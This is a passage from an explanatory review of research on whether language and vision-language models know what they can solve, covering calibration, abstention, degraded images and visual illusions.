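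In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved problems, which had no answer key. They asked the model to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then spent about three weeks trying to prove or disprove them. The researchers removed 13 entries that were already solved or badly stated, and checked the successful proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

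The model's average stated probability was 62%, but it settled only 9 of the remaining 87 problems, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, while a constant forecast of 10% would have scored 0.093. The probabilities were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC2 of 0.71. The model settled 3 of the 61 problems it rated below 70% and 6 of the 26 it rated 70% or higher.

Two features of the design weaken the result. The model had to supply 100 problems that it rated at 50% or more, so if it had found only 30, it would have had to inflate its ratings for the other 70 to meet the request. Five of the nine successes came from two groups of linked problems, so roughly six independent successes support the ranking.

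On some tasks, models are no more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could tell an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between models, so a high number was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct. This was a single, unusual task, but a user couldn't tell from a model's reply that its stated confidence was unreliable on that task.

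According to a summary by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, an influential 2023 comparison by Xiong and colleagues found mainly that models often overstated their confidence, though calibration tended to improve with capability. The best models have since become roughly calibrated, or even slightly underconfident, on moderately difficult questions, but they remain overconfident on questions they mostly get wrong.

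### Declining to answer

A model can also express doubt by not answering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. The result runs from −100 to 100. If an answer has a chance p of being right, giving it is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

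points on average, which is positive only when p is above 50%. A model that knew its own chances would answer above that point and decline below it.

In the November 2026 results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68%, which together with its score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and under 5% wrong. This scoring still put Gemini ahead because it declined to answer most of the questions it didn't get right.

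The site also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, but its score was only 20. That implies a hallucination rate of about 86%, so when GPT-5.5 didn't know the answer, it usually gave a wrong one anyway. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a lowest rate of 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. A year later, Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. The questions changed in between, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

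A low rate does not by itself show good judgement. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, however many it could have answered. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

### How much of their evidence models use

Unlike these tests, meta-d′ separates good self-assessment from easy questions. Servajean and Servajean calculated the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks with two possible answers. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the", which the researchers had deleted from about half the sentences. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each model completed 20,000 trials of the positive-or-negative task and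 10,000 of each of the others, with each sentence in a new conversation.

| Ratio of meta-d′ to d′ | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

All nine ratios are reliably below 1, so every model's confidence ratings left out some of its evidence, but none left out more than about a third. GPT-5's ratio barely changed between tasks, although its AUROC2 fell from 0.87 on the first to 0.73 on the second, mostly because the second task was harder. Mistral's ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.69, so a ratio measured on one task may not hold on another.

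Part of GPT-5's lead over DeepSeek might come from the difference in their reasoning settings. GPT-5 ran at its default, medium level of reasoning, while DeepSeek ran with reasoning switched off.

In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean asked whether the models act on their uncertainty when a mistake is costly. They ran the same three tasks without confidence ratings, and the prompt either mentioned no risk or warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk. They then measured the criterion c, which is the position of the cut-off between the two answers:

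c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

When c is zero, the cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. A positive c means the model needs stronger evidence to give the second answer, and a negative c means it needs stronger evidence to give the first.

On the positive-or-negative task, GPT-5's c was 0.25 with no warning, 0.93 when the second answer was the risky one, and −0.63 when the first was. With GPT-5's d′ of about 3.2 on this task, the rise from 0.25 to 0.93 means that it would wrongly give the second answer to about 0.5% of the sentences that called for the first, down from 3%, but would correctly give it to only about 76% of the sentences that called for it, down from 91%.

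GPT-5 shifted in the right direction on every task. The other two models usually did too, but by less. DeepSeek's c on the same task moved only from 0.21 to 0.31 in one case and to 0.14 in the other, and each of the two models did not adjust to one warning on one task.

A model could also produce such a shift by switching some of its answers at random. That would lower d′, because random switching discards evidence. In 23 of 27 comparisons between risk settings, d′ showed no clear change, which suggests that the models mostly switched their answers on doubtful sentences. Three of the four exceptions came from GPT-5, with differences of up to 41%, so the argument is weaker for GPT-5, which shifted most.

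### How the request changes the number

A model can express its confidence as a phrase or a number. Phrases are hard to score, because someone must first decide what probability a word like "probably" stands for. Numbers avoid that step, but models tend to reuse a few familiar ones.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models exam questions, school mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions, and asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available values, and each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right in 85% of those cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of its replies, and was right in 79% of those.

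When Dai and Wang changed the confidence scale from 0–100 to 0–20, their version of the meta-d′ ratio rose for every model, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.68 for Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model. A 0–5 scale was worse than either. On a 60–100 scale, GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69, as the models kept giving values near the top.

Part of that last fall may come from the method. Dai and Wang count a reply as confident if it lies above 90% of the scale's range, or above 95% in an alternative analysis. A reply of 95 passes the first threshold on a scale from 0 to 100, but fails it on a scale from 60 to 100, where it lies at 87.5% of the range. A model that gave 95 on both scales would therefore seem less confident on the second. Their ratio also treats right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus, which Cacioli criticised, so GPT-5.2's 0.92 is not comparable with the 0.83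 to 0.87 that Servajean and Servajean reported for GPT-5.

Calibration also depends on when and how a model is asked for its confidence. Meyer and colleagues first had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 state their confidence along with each answer to 99 trivia questions. Both were close to calibrated, with an ECE of 0.03 for DeepSeek and 0.05 for Claude. When the researchers then showed each model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was true, DeepSeek's average confidence fell to 78%, although 91% of its answers were right. Claude's calibration also worsened slightly, but its AUROC2 rose from 0.94 to 0.96.

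Rewording the request for a model's confidence, or asking for its probability of being wrong and subtracting that from one, changed the stated confidence by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% confidence threshold only because of the wording. A developer who sent every answer below 80% to a human reviewer would send different answers depending on the prompt's wording.

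A model that rates one candidate answer at a time can also give incompatible answers probabilities that add up to more than 1. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that knows nothing about a certain Kang Ji-hwan. It might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990, as if the mention of a claim were evidence for it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this by having Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judge ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. They measured its confidence in each answer by the probability of its "yes" token, a form of internal confidence. The probabilities for a question often added up to more than 1, and their total was higher on average for questions the model had got wrong.

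Their correction divides the confidence in the main answer by the total for all the incompatible answers, if that total is above 1. In the example, this gives 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.5. They then average the result with the agreement among sampled answers. Across several open and commercial models, ECE was lower than with the best alternative method by an average of 0.077 on one set of short questions and 0.092 on a harder set.

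Meyer and colleagues averaged stated confidence with the agreement among three samples, without the division, and found no reliable benefit, but the study's sample was small enough that they could easily have missed one. Another approach is to ask the model to rate all the options in a single prompt, so that it rates each one with the alternatives in the context. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions for 11 models.

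### Reasoning before answering

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they can be asked for their confidence before or after it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that these two requests concern different things. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem. Afterwards, it can estimate whether its particular answer is right. If a model solves a certain kind of problem half the time, 50% is a good forecast before every attempt, but 95% or 10% may be better after an attempt that it has been able to check. The forecasts for the open conjectures were made before reasoning, while ConfidenceBench asks for a rating along with the answer.

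Some reasoning seems to help a frontier model judge what it knows. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort. Its accuracy rose by less than two points, so most of the improvement came from better confidence estimates. High effort scored 0.121, which differs from the standard-effort score by no more than the variation between runs.

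Results for small open models are less encouraging. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems from three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The models gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the responses, and the values clustered near the top of the scale for wrong answers as well as right ones. Even after training that rewarded calibration, one model's confidence barely followed difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

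*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that, on problems designed to mislead, a larger reasoning budget can raise a small model's confidence without a matching rise in correctness. The paper does not claim that this holds for larger models. One plausible explanation is that a model judges its answer by the reasoning it has just written, so when a weak model reasons its way to a wrong answer, that reasoning can make it more confident in the answer.

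### Compared with people

The human volunteer on ConfidenceBench had one minute per question and could use the internet. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that two models had lower (better) Brier scores than the volunteer, but the difference was only 0.002, less than those models' own variation between runs. The volunteer also answered fewer questions correctly than either model. On the skill score, which adjusts for accuracy, the volunteer came first with about 0.50, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.44, and also had the lowest ECE. One person can't represent people in general, but the result gives no reason to think that frontier models are better than a careful human at judging how likely their answers are to be right.

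People share the models' main weakness, tending to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern, with slight underconfidence on ConfidenceBench and a large calibration error on *Humanity's Last Exam*. For both people and the model, confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder.

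The open conjectures may be another example. Khaitan and colleagues say that mathematicians are also poor judges of which problems they can solve, and often spend years on ones that lead nowhere. But they did not ask any mathematicians to rate the same 87 problems, so it is unknown whether an expert's estimate would have been closer to 10% than the model's estimate of 62%.

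## Can models that take images tell when they cannot see well?

The basic test starts with photographs that a model reads correctly. Researchers gradually blur them, darken them, add noise or cover part of them, and record the model's accuracy and confidence at each step. If the model can tell how well it can see, its confidence should fall along with its accuracy. When there are four answer options and nothing in the image is visible, guessing is right 25% of the time, so confidence should fall to about 25%.

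*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) ran an early version of this test on three commercial models. The models estimated their own uncertainty less accurately as the images got worse, and were overconfident in most experiments. The companies did not release token probabilities, so the study could not show whether the models' internal confidence had fallen.

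### Darkness

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated confidence with internal confidence in two open models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Each model chose the name of the dish in each of 100 food photographs from four options. Ferdous used the original photographs and copies with six kinds of damage common in phone pictures (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and low resolution), each at three levels.

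Most of the damage to the photographs had little effect on accuracy. Qwen2-VL was right on 99% of the clean photographs and on at least 87% in every condition except the darkest. In that condition, with brightness cut to 15% and noise added, its accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below chance, and SmolVLM's fell from 97% to 42%. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence dropped by only 3 percentage points, to 87%, and its average token probability dropped by 6 points. SmolVLM almost never gave a usable number when asked for its confidence, and its token probabilities also barely changed.

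In most of the other conditions, Qwen2-VL's token probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones very well (AUROC2 above 0.9), while its stated confidence usually separated them at close to chance. Ferdous concludes that small models hold information about their own errors that they do not put into words.

Some of these figures rest on very few errors, with only one for the clean photographs. The most blurred and lowest-resolution photographs provide better evidence because each set produced seven or eight errors. On these, token probabilities had an AUROC2 of 0.96 and 0.95, compared with 0.57 and 0.50 for stated confidence. SmolVLM showed the same pattern more weakly, and several of its results are indistinguishable from chance. In the darkest photographs, where a warning would have been most useful, token probabilities scored only 0.62 for Qwen2-VL and 0.54 for SmolVLM, and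 both margins of error include chance.

Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidence values with a single number fitted to questions with known answers. Qwen2-VL was slightly underconfident on clean photographs, so the fitted correction raised its confidence. This improved calibration in most conditions but increased the ECE from 0.65 to 0.76 in the darkest one.

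### Fog measured in metres

"Severe" blur in one study may be mild in another, which makes such results hard to compare. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, therefore simulated fog with a known visibility V, the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. The share of light that reaches the camera from an object z metres away is

t = e^(−3.912 × z / V)

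and grey haze replaces the rest. For an object 13.8 metres away, the median distance in their photographs, 42% of the light gets through when the visibility is 62.5 metres, but only 3% when it is 15.6 metres. The distances come from a program that estimates depth from a single photograph, so the figures in metres are approximate.

Five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters had to name the object inside a red box in 1,000 photographs, again with four options. Qwen3-VL-2B was right 99% of the time in clear images, 97% at a visibility of 62.5 metres, 74% at 15.6 metres, 38% at 7.8 metres and 25% at 3.9 metres. The other models' accuracy collapsed over the same range. In the thickest fog, with a visibility of about 2 metres, the results were:

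| | Accuracy, clear image | Accuracy, thickest fog | Internal confidence, thickest fog | Stated confidence, thickest fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99% | 25% | 81% | 90% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 98% | 24% | 68% | 93% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96% | 29% | 79% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99% | 31% | 84% | 61% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 85% | 25% | 38% | no usable number |

Fauzan and Surya define a model's blind spot by comparing the visibility at which its accuracy has fallen halfway to chance with the visibility at which its confidence has. Accuracy reached its halfway point at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres. For the first four models in the table, internal confidence had not reached its halfway point even in the thickest fog, where visibility was at least six times lower. SmolVLM2's internal confidence fell with its accuracy, but it was also too low when the image was fairly clear.

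Fauzan and Surya added an instruction to give a low confidence number if the image was too unclear to be sure, but it did not help. In the thickest fog, average stated confidence rose from 90% to 96% for Qwen3-VL-2B and fell from 94% to 90% for InternVL3.5-2B.

ImageNet-C, a standard set of image corruptions, would not have revealed the problem because its fog is milder. Fauzan and Surya estimate that its five fog levels are equivalent to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres. At every level, all five models stayed within 5 percentage points of their accuracy on clear images, so their high confidence would have looked justified.

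Results on medical images are similar. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested eight measures of uncertainty on 12 models that answered questions about such images. The measures worked worst where the models were least accurate. When the researchers hid the correct option, accuracy collapsed but the measured uncertainty barely changed.

### Larger and newer models

The models in the darkness and fog experiments are small, and stronger models do better, but not always. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the stated confidence of commercial and open models on videos, factual questions, mathematics and exam questions with images. On the exam questions, OpenAI's o3 had an ECE of 0.047, against 0.245 for o1 and 0.321 for GPT-4.1. Their accuracies were much closer, at 74%, 70% and 65%. Xuan and colleagues attribute o3's better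 calibration to its ability to work with the image while it reasons, for example by zooming in. But o4-mini, the only other model in the study with this ability, had an ECE of 0.388 on one of the mathematics sets, so the ability doesn't guarantee good calibration.

The models also received the same problems in two forms, such as a mathematical function drawn as a graph and written as an equation. If a model reads graphs less reliably than equations, it should be less confident about the graphs.

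| ECE (lower is better) | As a picture | As text |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| o1 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.431 | 0.200 |

All but o3 of the ten models in the main comparison were worse calibrated when the problems were given as pictures. Many of them solved fewer problems in this form but stayed highly confident.

Xuan and colleagues tried to correct this by asking for confidence in two stages. The model first described the picture and rated its confidence in the description, then solved the problem with that rating in view. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the ECE fell from 0.431 to 0.365, while accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.0%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Its average confidence would then have fallen only from about 97% to 94%, and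 half the improvement in ECE would have come from getting more answers right.

The newest commercial models predict fairly well how much accuracy they will lose when an image is poor. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) tested 27 open models and six commercial ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Kim and Moon showed each model three example questions at a given level of blur, noise, compression or occlusion, and asked how many of 100 such questions it would get right. They compared the predicted loss of accuracy with the actual loss. As a benchmark, they used the average loss of the other open models, which can be looked up without asking the tested model anything.

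Nearly all the open models predicted that blur and occlusion would lower their accuracy, but most predicted too large a drop, often to zero. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions cannot fall that far, because guesses are sometimes right. The open models' predictions were on average 15 percentage points further from the truth than a benchmark prediction based on how other models performed. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closer, but their predictions were still 2 and 3 points further from the truth than the benchmark.

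This pessimism is nearly the opposite of the flat confidence in the fog and darkness experiments. Kim and Moon asked about a class of images in advance, whereas the other two studies asked about an answer the model had just given. A model may have learned from text that blur makes pictures hard to read but be unable to apply this to the picture it is given.

Kim and Moon also looked for the kind of hidden knowledge that Ferdous described. They had each model answer five questions on each of 11 kinds of visual task, and identified where it did better or worse than other models' results would suggest. These strengths and weaknesses had an average correlation of 0.26 with token probabilities, 0.13 with the confidence models stated after answering, and 0.12 with the predictions they made in advance. The last figure is not reliably above zero. Token probabilities therefore carry some information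 that the models' statements lack, but a correlation of 0.26 is weak, and far from the near-perfect separation that Ferdous reported for one small model.

### Permission to decline

The food and fog experiments forced the models to choose an answer. Fauzan and Surya repeated the fog test with a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". At a visibility of 7.8 metres, the four models with large blind spots chose it 85% to 97% of the time. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B chose it for 93% of the questions, although it stated 90% confidence on average when it had to name an object. The unclear images could evidently change the model's answers but not its stated confidence.

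The effect depends on the wording. When the fifth option was "I don't know", Qwen3-VL-2B chose it for 53% of the questions at 7.8 metres, down from 85%. SmolVLM2 chose the "too unclear" option for 96% of the clear images, so its choice didn't indicate whether there was fog. When asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the boxed object was a bicycle, the other four models hardly ever declined to answer. In thick fog they nearly always answered "no", perhaps because the named object wasn't visible.

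Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found a similar effect with images that fit none of the available categories and with images that are inherently ambiguous. Newer and larger models handled these images better than earlier ones, but they tended to follow instructions so strictly that, when told to classify an image, they often confidently named a category even if the image was unclear or fit none of them. With ordinary photographs, telling the models to abstain when uncertain made them almost perfectly reliable in several settings.

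The instruction did not work for classifying galaxies by shape. Wang and Nalisnick attribute this to a lack of the specialised knowledge a model needs to tell which galaxies are hard to classify. They suggest finding such cases without an answer key by having the model describe each image several times and checking how much its descriptions vary.

A larger test of declining uses video. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, built 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes. One member of each pair has a question that the video answers. In the other, a single change makes the answer impossible to determine. Either a wall hides the outcome, or the video stops while, for example, dice are still tumbling, or the video stays the same and the question becomes unanswerable. The score is

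PECS = accuracy × max(0, correct refusals − false refusals)

Accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right. Correct refusals are the share of unanswerable questions that it declines, and false refusals are the share of answerable ones that it declines. A model with 70% accuracy that declines 40% of the unanswerable questions and 5% of the answerable ones scores 0.7 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.245. A model that always declines or never declines scores 0.

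Pramono and colleagues tested 16 models with two main prompts. The standard prompt did not mention declining, while the guided prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. These are five of the results:

| | Accuracy, standard prompt | Correct refusals, standard | Correct refusals, guided | PECS, standard | PECS, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 49% | 78% | 0.292 | 0.467 |
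| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 70% | 38% | 66% | 0.246 | 0.441 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 30% | 83% | 0.199 | 0.564 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% | 18% | 64% | 0.126 | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 3% | 34% | 0.018 | 0.224 |

The published scores are averages over four sets of pairs, so applying the formula to the averages in the table gives slightly different results. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score with the standard prompt, although it was the least accurate of the five models in the table. The guided prompt improved all five models' scores without noticeably reducing their accuracy. A low score with the standard prompt may therefore reflect how a model interprets the request as well as what it can recognise.

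Models also detected impossible questions more often than missing visual evidence. In the benchmark's original evaluation, where models declined less often overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 55% of the unanswerable questions about the dice and similar scenes, such as one about a ball of a colour that did not exist. It declined only 7% when the question was sensible but the video stopped too early. A model can detect many of the impossible questions from the text alone, but it needs the video to detect that the ending is missing.

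Pramono and colleagues argue that the models represent internally that evidence is missing but fail to express it. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to distinguish answerable from unanswerable cases in Qwen3-VL-8B. On a kind of unanswerable case it had not been trained on, the probe scored between 0.57 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did about as well on cases the model had answered anyway. With the guided prompt, shifting the vectors in the direction that marked unanswerable cases made the model decline 54% of answerable questions, up from 11%. With the standard prompt, the share rose only from 0% to 1%.

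The upper end of that range somewhat overstates how well the probes work, because the researchers picked the best-performing network layer for each test. A probe might also detect a wall or a shortened video without the model having computed that the question has no answer. But some probes trained on unanswerable questions about intact videos also worked on altered videos with sensible questions, which is hard to explain by walls or video length alone.

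### Answering without looking

A model can answer a question about a picture from patterns in language, without using the picture. Asked about the speed-limit sign, a model that relied on what such signs usually say would be as accurate and as confident in thick fog as in clear air, so it would appear to see well and to be calibrated. Fauzan and Surya cite DriveBench, a benchmark of driving questions in which models often answered from general knowledge or cues in the text when the image was degraded or missing.

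Researchers can expose this by asking the same questions with a blank image. The accuracy that remains comes from the wording, the options and general knowledge, so only accuracy above that level can come from the picture. In Fauzan and Surya's pilot study, accuracy with a blank image was between 11% and 16%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the wrong options were more typical objects than the right one. For the main study, they chose wrong options that were about as common as the right answers, and accuracy was 24% to 30% with a plain grey image and 25% to 29% with a photograph of a different scene. The high accuracy on clear images must therefore have come from the pictures.

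In the same check, some models' confidence depended little on what they could see. When shown a grey rectangle, Gemma-4-E2B stated an average confidence of 99% in its choice of object, InternVL3.5-2B 92%, Qwen3-VL-2B 90% and Qwen3-VL-4B 65%. These averages are close to the ones for the thickest fog. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that most models still answered yes or no when asked whether an object was in an image that was extremely degraded or absent, and rarely chose "unknown" even when it was an option.

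The comparison can also be used to measure confidence. Suppose a model gives "60" a probability of 0.90 with the photograph of the sign and 0.85 with a blank image. The photograph has contributed little, and the 0.90 mostly reflects what is usually written on such signs. If the probability with the blank image were 0.40, the photograph would have contributed much more. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) bases a confidence estimate on this kind of comparison.

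Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, change the image only slightly. They adapt semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. They argue that agreement among samples can be misleading for images because the vectors representing an ambiguous picture may already favour one reading, so sampling repeatedly from them gives the same answer each time. Rewording the question produces more varied answers, but they found that much of this variety reflects sensitivity to the wording.

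To measure visual semantic entropy, a developer asks a model the same question about slightly altered copies of an image. If the model answers 60 for six copies and 80 for four, a small change in the image is enough to change its reading. The score measures how widely the groups of answers are spread, with larger groups counting for more. In tests with five models and five sets of questions, Ta and colleagues report that this method estimated uncertainty better than earlier ones. Because it measures internal confidence, a developer can use it to detect an ambiguous image even if the model doesn't say it is uncertain. However, a model that answers from habit will give the same answer for every copy, so it will look certain.

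### Confidence as testimony

All these tests compare confidence with how often answers are right. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 paper, argues that applying this standard to stated confidence is a category error. On this view, a token probability resembles a measurement, which it makes sense to check against outcomes, while "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, which listeners judge by the speaker's reasons and responses to objections. A model that reports on a picture is like an eyewitness, whose reliability depends on how well they could see.

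The paper proposes three standards. The first is sensitivity to defeaters, which are facts that undermine the grounds for a claim. For example, a witness who learns that mud covered part of a sign should become less sure of having read it correctly. The second is that confidence should fit the reasons given, so a model that describes the last digit as illegible should not claim 95% confidence. The third is coherence between image and text.

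As an illustration, the paper tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 images with noise, occlusion, challenges in the text and "empty pressure" (pushback with no new evidence). The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but under mild degradation its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even as the evidence it cited grew weaker. The paper accepts that an overall calibration score would reveal the overconfidence, but argues that it would miss the mismatch between the model's stated confidence and the reasons it gave.

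The two standards can conflict when degradation is mild. Qwen3-VL-2B was still right 97% of the time in fog with a visibility of 62.5 metres, so confidence near the maximum was correct. If the model had lowered its confidence to 70% because the image was visibly worse, it would have responded to the weaker evidence but misled anyone who relied on the number. How far confidence should fall depends on how much accuracy falls, which can only be measured by checking the model's answers.

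The reasons a model gives can also mislead a listener. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 answers from each of six models to questions that could not be answered from the video. Between 87% and 99% of the answers described things that were not in the video. A listener who trusted specific visual detail would have believed most of them.

A model may also change its mind without having weighed an objection. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of text conversations, found that stated confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and that it followed the number of turns rather than the evidence. To pass the defeater test, a model would have to lower its confidence more after a good objection than after an empty one at the same point in the conversation.

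Still, reasons can give a listener information that a calibrated number cannot. "The second digit is blurred" suggests taking a closer photograph, which "80% sure" does not. Researchers can also test whether a model's confidence is sensitive to evidence by scoring calibration separately for each level of fog and each kind of challenge, so that good results on clear images don't hide bad ones in fog. A person can judge whether the reasons are convincing, but software that sends every answer below 80% confidence to a human reviewer uses only the number, and it will send the wrong answers if that number doesn't match how often the model is right.

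## What do visual illusions test, and how do models answer them?

A visual illusion misleads the viewer about one thing in a sharp picture, whereas fog and darkness remove information from the picture. In the well-known Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length have a pair of fins at each end. The fins on one line fold back over the shaft, as on a double-headed arrow, and the fins on the other spread outwards. The line with outward fins looks longer, even after the viewer has measured both.

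In a visual illusion, "Which line looks longer?" and "Which line is longer?" have different right answers. With an ordinary picture the answers are usually the same, so a correct reply is little evidence of which question the system answered or how it reached its answer. Illusions can also show whether a system's confidence changes when its evidence is misleading.

In signal detection theory, blur weakens the evidence x, so x falls near the cut-off more often and a good observer becomes less sure. An illusion instead shifts x to one side. Suppose an observer judges which of two lines is longer with a d′ of 2, and a longer upper line normally puts x about 1 above the cut-off. If the fins on the lines shift x down by 3, it lands 2 below the cut-off. An observer that doesn't know about the shift will answer "the lower line" with 98% confidence, which would be the right confidence if nothing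 had shifted the evidence. An observer that knows the size of the shift can add it back and judge as well as it would without the illusion.

### Being fooled and being badly calibrated

A person can be fooled by an illusion and still be well calibrated overall. Suppose someone compares 100 pairs of lines, 90 plain and ten Müller-Lyer figures, and states 90% confidence every time. If they get all the plain pairs right and all ten figures wrong, their expected calibration error is 0 across the 100 pairs, but on the ten figures alone they are 90% confident and always wrong. Someone else who measures every pair with a ruler, gets all 100 right and says "60% sure" each time is poorly calibrated, even though no illusion fools them.

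People's confidence usually follows their accuracy, but experiments can make the two diverge. In the 2026 review *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev counts well over 50 perception studies that did so in the last 15 years. In one, people judged which way a striped patch was tilted. Adding vertical patches around it made their judgements less accurate but raised their confidence when they were wrong. In another, a magnetic pulse to the visual part of the brain lowered performance and raised confidence.

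One explanation is variance neglect, Rahnev's term for failing to allow for changes in how noisy the evidence is. For example, an observer with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time. If the observer reports high confidence whenever x is more than 1.5 from the cut-off, that happens on 18% of trials. If the noise and the distance between the two averages both double, and the observer keeps the same confidence threshold, high confidence rises to 51% of trials while accuracy stays at 69%.

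These two experiments show that people can be confidently wrong about something in plain view. Neither used a classic illusion, though, so they don't show how confident people are when an illusion fools them. A model that is 95% sure two equal lines differ is miscalibrated on those pictures, but we would need confidence ratings from both models and people to tell whether it judges its own perception worse than a person does.

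### Do models see what people see?

Research on illusions in vision-language models began by testing whether the models make the same mistakes as people. In *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) edited 16 illusions of colour, size and perspective into 100 images with 1,600 test items. In one task, a model saw two balls of the same colour, first on a plain background and then in surroundings that make one look different to people. For each picture, the model had to say whether the colours were the same.

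The pair of answers is more informative than either answer alone. Zhang and colleagues classed "same" followed by "different" as humanlike, and "same" both times as free of the illusion. They set aside pairs that began with "different", because a model that cannot match two colours on a plain background cannot be used to test for an illusion. These made up a large share of the answers. Larger models tended to answer more like people, but each of the two model families tested for this trend had only four sizes to compare.

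None of the tasks asked models for their confidence. The question "are they the same colour?" is also ambiguous, because a model that answers "different" could be wrong about the colours or fairly describing how they look.

By the end of 2024, the leading models often gave the textbook answer to famous illusions. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested whether they would also give that answer when there was no illusion. For each of ten famous illusions, he made a look-alike in which things are as they appear. The Müller-Lyer look-alike has shafts of obviously different lengths, and the look-alike of the duck-rabbit drawing is an ordinary duck. He also made simpler control pictures for nine of the ten.

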